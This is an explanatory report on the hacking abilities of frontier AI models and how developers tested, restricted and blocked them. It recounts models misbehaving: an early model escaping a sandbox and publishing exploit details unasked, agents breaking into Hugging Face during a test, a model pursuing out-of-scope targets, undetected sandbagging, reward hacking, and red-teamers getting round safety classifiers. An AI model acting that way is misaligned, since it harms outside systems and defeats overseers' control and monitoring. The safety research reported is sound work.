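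AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Here too, the improvement looks much more sudden when measured by completed attacks than by completed steps.

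The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access, but that the tests cannot show whether it could defeat good defences. Anthropic reports that in other external tests, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

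The results also depended on which version AISI tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in the model's development, finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, of an industrial network, that the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version, which helps explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was nothing special.

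Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The review treats CyberGym as close to its ceiling and uses a later Anthropic figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on that test smaller than Anthropic first reported.

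Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to people looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The best counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had.

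Finding little in one unusually clean program is weak evidence about how the model would do on ordinary software. Still, the evidence is clearly stronger for its gains in writing exploits, which are large and show up on several independent benchmarks, than for its skill at finding flaws, which nobody has yet separated from the effect of the money spent on using it. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

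### In what sense the ability was unintended

Anthropic wanted defenders to have this hacking ability, since the company used the model to find and fix flaws, but not criminals.

Earlier models had shown signs of this ability. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) described models as advancing towards human-level hacking in some scenarios. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 36% in February 2025 with ten tries at each, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% that autumn. Mythos Preview solved every puzzle Anthropic gave it on every try. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Carlini and colleagues say the progress in exploit writing "should be no surprise", because most exploits chain together techniques that experts already understand.

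The timing was more surprising. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On Epoch AI's central estimate, someone following the trend would have expected a model this good at exploits around November 2026. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos still did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. That may be right, but forecasters could have used this reasoning only if they knew how large the next model would be.

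The hardest question to settle is whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to hack. The breadth of the improvement supports Anthropic's account that it did not do so explicitly. The model got better at attacking browsers, operating systems and ordinary programs, and it also led on many ordinary coding tests. Practice on one kind of exploit would probably have produced a narrower gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat the earlier trend, which fits the idea that hacking skill follows from general skill, although OpenAI might have trained for it too.

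Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately left out work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploits and malware. Anthropic says Claude's earlier hacking skills were byproducts of building a generally useful assistant.

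But the same document is the best evidence against a strong reading of "not trained for". Six months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic was openly training a model to do much of what an intruder does. An intruder also has to find flaws and probe networks, and proving that a flaw is real requires triggering it, which is the first step on ExploitBench's ladder. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer*, online in January 2026, sought staff for a "Cybersecurity RL" team who would build reinforcement learning tasks and deliver their work into production training runs. The advertisement describes the aim as defensive, and Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos Preview does not mention the team.

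Ordinary coding practice with automatic grading may have contributed even if no task involved security, because writing exploits draws on the same habits of close reading and checking. Models in training also sometimes get a reward by finding a loophole in the grading instead of doing the task. The pseudonymous commentator uberdavid argues in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* that rewarding this strengthens a habit of looking for rules that the designers assumed would hold but did not enforce, which is close to looking for a security flaw. The mechanism is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered for this model.

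The pre-training text also taught the model something about exploits. When Anthropic asked it to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs published earlier. Carlini and colleagues therefore put more weight on flaws that nobody had found before, since the model could not have memorised those. Success with new flaws rules out copying a ready-made answer, but the model could still have learned general techniques from published examples, as human experts do.

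The most reasonable reading of "explicitly" is that Anthropic did not make exploit writing a goal but trained the model on much of what exploit writing requires. Some retellings left out the word. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, says Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks", which is a much stronger claim than the company made.

Outsiders cannot check even the weaker claim. The system card describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says that Anthropic filtered the data, but does not list what the filters removed or which tasks Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. Training the model again without any security tasks and comparing the two versions would settle the question, but only Anthropic could do this, at great expense.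 Publishing how many of the training tasks rewarded the model for crashing or breaking into something would cost much less and reveal no exploits.

### Restricting access instead of removing the ability

Anthropic left the ability in the model and restricted who could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

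Classifiers monitored these users for signs of misuse, from tasks that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm, to common ones, such as looking for software flaws. They blocked nothing in this release because defenders needed the same functions. Mythos Preview's partners therefore had nearly all of the model's hacking ability, and safety depended mainly on Anthropic having chosen them well. The company planned stricter blocking for any general release. In later Claude models, it weakened, omitted or blocked hacking ability.

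Anthropic delayed a public release mainly to give defenders a head start. When it announced the model, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so a public release would have let attackers look for the same ones. Anthropic expects language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but fears a difficult period before then. It also wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. Removing the model's hacking ability would have undermined the plan, which relied on that ability to find and patch flaws.

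Accidents were a further concern. Understanding AI recounts how researchers asked an early version to try to break out of a sealed test environment and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It broke out and emailed him, then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being asked. In ordinary use inside the company, early versions sometimes got into resources that staff had deliberately kept from them. Anthropic says the later version is less prone to this, but a model that can hack may do so to finish a task for a user who never mentioned hacking.

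Anthropic voluntarily decided not to sell the model to everyone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds, would not have prevented a general sale, and a footnote in the system card says the decision did not stem from that policy. The company's summary of its assessment under the policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking.

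Critics have questioned both the evidence and the motive. A sceptic whom Marcus quotes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the human role in finding the flaws was unclear. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that Anthropic did not give the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. Anthropic had reported that its human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sent them the reports that its own screening had rated most serious, so the figure reveals little about how many worthless reports the model produced. The criticism has less force for the memory flaws that made up most of Anthropic's examples, because a standard tool can confirm those automatically.

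Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some of the reports it was still keeping secret, which will let it prove later that it had those reports in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprints prove nothing about what the reports contain until Anthropic releases them.

Understanding AI suggests other possible motives for withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve so large a model, and it may have wanted to keep a lead over its competitors. The model cost five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was already rationing its existing products at busy hours. These motives are compatible with a sincere worry about hacking, but because caution may have cost Anthropic little here, the decision is weak evidence of how a developer would act if caution were expensive.

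People can also get around access restrictions. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a note by the advisory firm SingerLewak, mentions reports that someone had accessed the model without permission through an outside vendor. As of 29 April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained exactly what went wrong.

Anthropic never expected the restriction to last long, even without leaks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for an equally small group of companies. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, and anyone can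 download its weights without applying.

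## OpenAI's Astra: what developers test for before release and what follows

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

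Astra, which OpenAI later sold as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company rated Critical. OpenAI gave it that rating for its hacking ability and released it two days later.

### From suspicion to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

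The company then paused all internal work on Astra except work that met stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking the ExploitGym hacking test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not discover the break-in until a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model took part, but Astra did not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause, which applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Engineers used the time to harden the company's research systems and extend monitoring. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI attributes it to the break-in, not to Astra's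 test results.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and argued that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, the company began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days.

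Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives accounts it considers risky a version that refuses more. Automated monitors also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and can stop a task that appears to exceed what the user authorised.

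None of this removed the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, compares ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security professionals. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

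### How testers reach a verdict

The evaluations begin with a threat model, an account of how someone might use the model to cause severe harm and what currently makes that difficult. For hacking, OpenAI's scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in at major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. For biology at the High level, the scenario is a novice trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that the novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down.

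Testers cannot safely let someone attempt the harm, so they choose proxy tasks that require the same skills. In biology, OpenAI gives the model a laboratory procedure containing a mistake and asks what went wrong. If the threat model is wrong about what stops people from causing the harm, testers learn little about the danger from a good score on these questions.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers give the model suitable tools and instructions, let it work for a long time and allow several attempts. In one hacking test, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents that handle parts of a task.

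Refusals complicate the scoring, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse, or adjust the score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biology, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. OpenAI also counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised the score to 54, or 90%. Leaving those 16 questions out instead would have given 38 out of 44, or 86%. Only the unadjusted score falls below OpenAI's 80% threshold.

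The fourth step is to compare the model's score with human experts' scores, which often determine the threshold. In three of OpenAI's four tests for High biological ability, the threshold is roughly the score an expert needs to beat 80% of the other experts. In the hands-on test, it is the score for giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Biology test | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
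|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Most common expert answers | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI regards these thresholds as indications, and is considering retiring two of the tests because models may be near the maximum score. OpenAI tested for Critical biological ability with four harder prediction tasks, and Astra fell short of all four thresholds, which were based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

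The Critical rating for hacking relied much more on judgement, because no test score corresponds to "many hardened systems". OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a well-defended browser and an operating system. They could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, it had an exploit that took control of the computer through the browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some standard protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

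Irregular, an outside security firm, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular never saw Astra break into a target with its full defences in place, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from those of OpenAI's experts because of the choice of targets or the time allowed. OpenAI's experts showed that Astra can defeat at least some strong defences, but it is harder to establish from so few targets whether it can defeat "many".

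In the final step, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards the model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Outsiders may supply evidence, but OpenAI decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

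One success in testing is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but failures don't prove that it lacks one, because it might succeed with better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. A developer that waits for proof of a dangerous ability might act too late, while one that acts on doubt alone will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

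Anthropic faced the same problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded them. The average score was 25% for people who had only the internet and 63% for those who also had Opus 4.

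Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called precautionary and provisional. Classifiers blocked dangerous answers about such weapons, and better security made the weights harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not get these protections. Anthropic could wait until release to add the safeguards for users, but OpenAI had to act during development because Astra might itself break into something during a test.

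A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability agrees to treat the model as dangerous until it has evidence to the contrary, but does not agree to stop work, delay the release or remove the capability. Fortune (2026) quotes a promise in OpenAI's framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's response in August, when it set stricter rules and paused only the work that broke them, can be read as consistent with that wording. It fell short if the promise meant stopping all work on Astra until the safeguards were in place and tested. The promise also applies to a model that has reached the threshold, so OpenAI had some freedom to decide how to respond when it only suspected that Astra had done so.

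### What policies and laws require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares developers' policies. The policies generally describe when to test a model, how to avoid underestimating its capabilities, and when to halt development because safeguards are not ready. The details vary, and companies can change them.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for these documents to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

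Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back any model whose required safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and committed instead to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for AI systems that could speed up AI research. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal body must approve before general release.

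The law requires some of these practices. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks from hacking and biological weapons. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, offers one voluntary way to comply. Developers who sign it must write a safety framework, make serious efforts to elicit their models' capabilities in testing, report serious incidents, and decide whether each risk is acceptable before release. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards or hold the model back. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and giving access in stages.

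California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

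The law could therefore make a voluntary promise enforceable, but only if the promise is in the document a developer publishes to comply with it. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond the law, so California may not be able to enforce everything in it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The work on Astra that OpenAI paused in August was all internal.

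These policies and laws require some mixture of testing, safeguards and disclosure, but none requires a developer to remove a dangerous ability. The EU code comes closest, because it can keep a model off the market if the risk is unacceptable, and one of its suggested safeguards, data filtering, can prevent an ability from forming. But a developer can also satisfy the code with refusals and restricted access.

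### Why a test can miss an ability

A model may do badly on a test because of how the testers worded the questions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that an OpenAI model already available to customers solved 17.7% of the arithmetic word problems in one collection. When Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each problem, the same model solved 78.7% without any retraining. If the task had been dangerous, an evaluation without those words would have badly underestimated the risk, and users could have discovered the difference after release.

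Scoring can also miss successes. While preparing to test Astra, OpenAI found that the public version of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, could not always identify the cause of a crash correctly, which limited how well any model could score. OpenAI added a second AI agent to investigate each attempt and told the test's maintainers about the problem.

Some failures appear only when a model acts outside its assigned task. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but experts interviewed by Fortune after the Hugging Face break-in asked whether the company's models had already crossed that threshold. The tests had measured how well the model could attack the targets it was given, which does not show whether it would attack the systems around them. OpenAI later tested this in a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without the safeguards on OpenAI's public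 products, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed it to try, so this isn't evidence that Astra held back in the tests that determined its rating. But it makes a low score and an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of safety than they used to be. The risk matters more for the biology tests, where Astra fell below the threshold, than for its Critical rating, which was based on exploits it demonstrated.

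### Why a high score can exaggerate the danger

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had fully exploited about half of the flaws. But information about some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data, which could have inflated its score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and even found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so memory cannot explain the whole improvement.

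Models can also pick up clues that a test's designers left by accident. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would.

Even an accurate score on written questions may not predict how much a model helps in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a direct test of this, run between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or the internet alone. Participants attempted physical laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work needed to produce a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators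 did not know which group each participant was in.

The study mainly measured how many participants completed the core set of tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% (four people) did, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

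So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. The trial therefore counts against the idea that models of that period could turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not show that the models were useless, or what a trained biologist could have done with them.

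It also gives reason to doubt how far developers can rely on written tests. In Anthropic's trial, where volunteers only had to write a plan, those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. The two trials used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but written plans leave out the manual work at which most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its view that Astra's biological ability is High, but such studies can take months. The novice trial took place in the summer of 2025 and its results came out the following February, whereas Astra was released 27 days after the first warning.

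## Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Fable 5: weakening, omitting or blocking hacking ability

OpenAI left Astra's hacking ability in the model and restricted who could use it. By then, Anthropic had spent several months trying a wider range of approaches. After announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried to weaken hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7. In June it sold its strongest model to the public as Fable 5, with the hacking ability intact but blocked. It says it left security tasks out of the training of Opus 5, which it released in July. Anthropic ran many of the same tests on these models, so the results give a rough idea of how much each approach achieved.

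### Weakening the ability in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. In the release post, Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, and that during training the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". "Differentially" presumably means that Anthropic tried to reduce hacking ability without reducing other abilities. The post does not describe the efforts or whether they worked. Anthropic might have filtered the data, used unlearning, or given the model fewer security tasks in reinforcement learning.

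Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic rated its hacking ability as roughly similar to that of Opus 4.6. Both solved 96% of the Cybench puzzles. On CyberGym, which requires the model to trigger a known flaw, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview scored 83%. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 wrote a working exploit in 1.2% of attempts, Opus 4.6 in 0.8% and Mythos Preview in 72%. Opus 4.7 made partial progress in 45% of attempts, about twice as often as Opus 4.6. (Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35%, which is still an improvement.)

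So hacking ability did not fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's efforts to weaken it may still have had an effect, because Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering. If hacking ability normally rises with coding ability, similar hacking scores could mean that something limited the increase.

Results for the next model, Opus 4.8, offer some support for this. On an index that combines many tests of general ability, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was small, but hacking scores rose much more. Opus 4.8 scored 79% on CyberGym and wrote working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts. On ExploitBench, it demonstrated an average of 5.5 of the 16 abilities, compared with 3.7 for Opus 4.7. These results would make sense if training had held down hacking ability in Opus 4.7 but not in Opus 4.8, though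 other changes in training could also explain them. However, Opus 4.7 did better on a harder version of Anthropic's crash severity test, reaching the second-highest grade on three targets, while Opus 4.8 reached it on none.

To measure the reduction properly, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained in the same way but without the efforts to weaken its hacking ability. The release post mentions neither such a comparison nor an attempt to restore the ability by fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning test, nobody outside the company can tell whether the ability that Opus 4.7 lacks was removed, was suppressed, or would never have developed anyway.

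Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block the most dangerous hacking requests, rather than relying on the reduction. It treated the release as a trial of safeguards it would need for stronger models. The classifiers had a far more obvious effect than the reduction, cutting the model's CyberGym score from 73% to 7% and its Firefox score to zero.

### Leaving security tasks out of training

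Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately gave Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 no training focused on hacking. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 system card that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that the model's skill in this area probably comes from general improvements. Like Mythos Preview, Opus 5 may still have learned about cybersecurity from public internet text in its training data.

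Opus 5 turned out to be much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. The table compares both with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for these tests.

| Test and result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash severity: at least a crash | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Crash severity: complete control | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
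| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% of attempts | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: running any code | 2 of 410 attempts | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack completed | 24.4% of attempts | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The system card for Mythos 5 lists a score of 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the first row, but Anthropic's other two system cards indicate that this was the share of targets where it failed. CyScenarioBench, made by the security firm Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

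Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. On Firefox, when Opus 5 made at least partial progress, it produced a working exploit 60% of the time, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

The likely reason is that finding flaws overlaps more with ordinary programming than exploiting them does, since programmers have to find a fault before they can fix it. Turning a flaw into an exploit requires controlling what ends up where in the computer's memory and getting past protections against this, and programmers rarely need to do either. A model trained only on general coding would therefore get plenty of practice at finding flaws but little at exploiting them.

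Exploit writing also seems to come with general ability, without special training, though it appears later. Opus 5 wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says neither model had such training.

It is also unclear whether leaving out security tasks caused the gap in hacking ability between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of its choice of training. But Anthropic also says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and Mythos Preview wrote more working Firefox exploits than Opus 5. If that means Mythos Preview's training left out security tasks too, the omission cannot explain why Opus 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. Mythos models belong to a larger and more expensive class, which might explain it, but Opus 5 equalled or beat Mythos 5 on many general tests, so a difference in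 general ability is not an obvious explanation either. Anthropic could clear this up by saying how much security training each model received.

The time limit also affects how the models compare. Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5* notes that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per flaw but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 apparently makes better use of long attempts, so a short test would have hidden much of its advantage.

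For some attacks, Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits made little difference. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. An early version of Mythos 5 had completed it in 6. On a newer simulation with some basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model, although Mythos 5 got further on average. The simulated networks have outdated software, badly configured systems and reused passwords, so an intruder can make progress without inventing new exploits. The institute judged the two models similarly capable, once they have access, of attacking small, weakly defended networks like those of many real organisations.

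### Selling one model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model, with identical weights, under two names. Mythos 5 went to the Project Glasswing partners, who defend important software, while Fable 5 went on general sale with extra classifiers.

According to Anthropic, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes and produces text. The probe uses little enough compute to run on all traffic. If it flags a conversation, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful hacking requests determines whether to block the request, taking the probe's output into account. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user sees which model answered. Other classifiers do the same for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another company's model, and for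 work on building competing frontier models.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic said its classifiers would not affect more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure is an average across all users, and the classifiers may intervene in most sessions for people who work in security. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work by then. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers attackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 does.

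That conclusion holds only if attackers can't get around the classifiers, which is much harder to test than whether they block a direct request. For example, Opus 4.8's classifiers reduced its CyberGym score from 79% to 1%. But when Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns to try different approaches, it got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of harmful tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and on only 5% with Fable 5.

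Human attackers also had limited success. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. However, participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point after being blocked. Testers at the AI Security Institute got further, obtaining answers to individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale.

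In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit still can't do much damage. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had blocked exploit writing but let people look for security flaws. Fable 5 blocked both, so programmers could not use it to check their own code.

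### The June order and its end

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic thought the researchers had got only as far as the safety margin.

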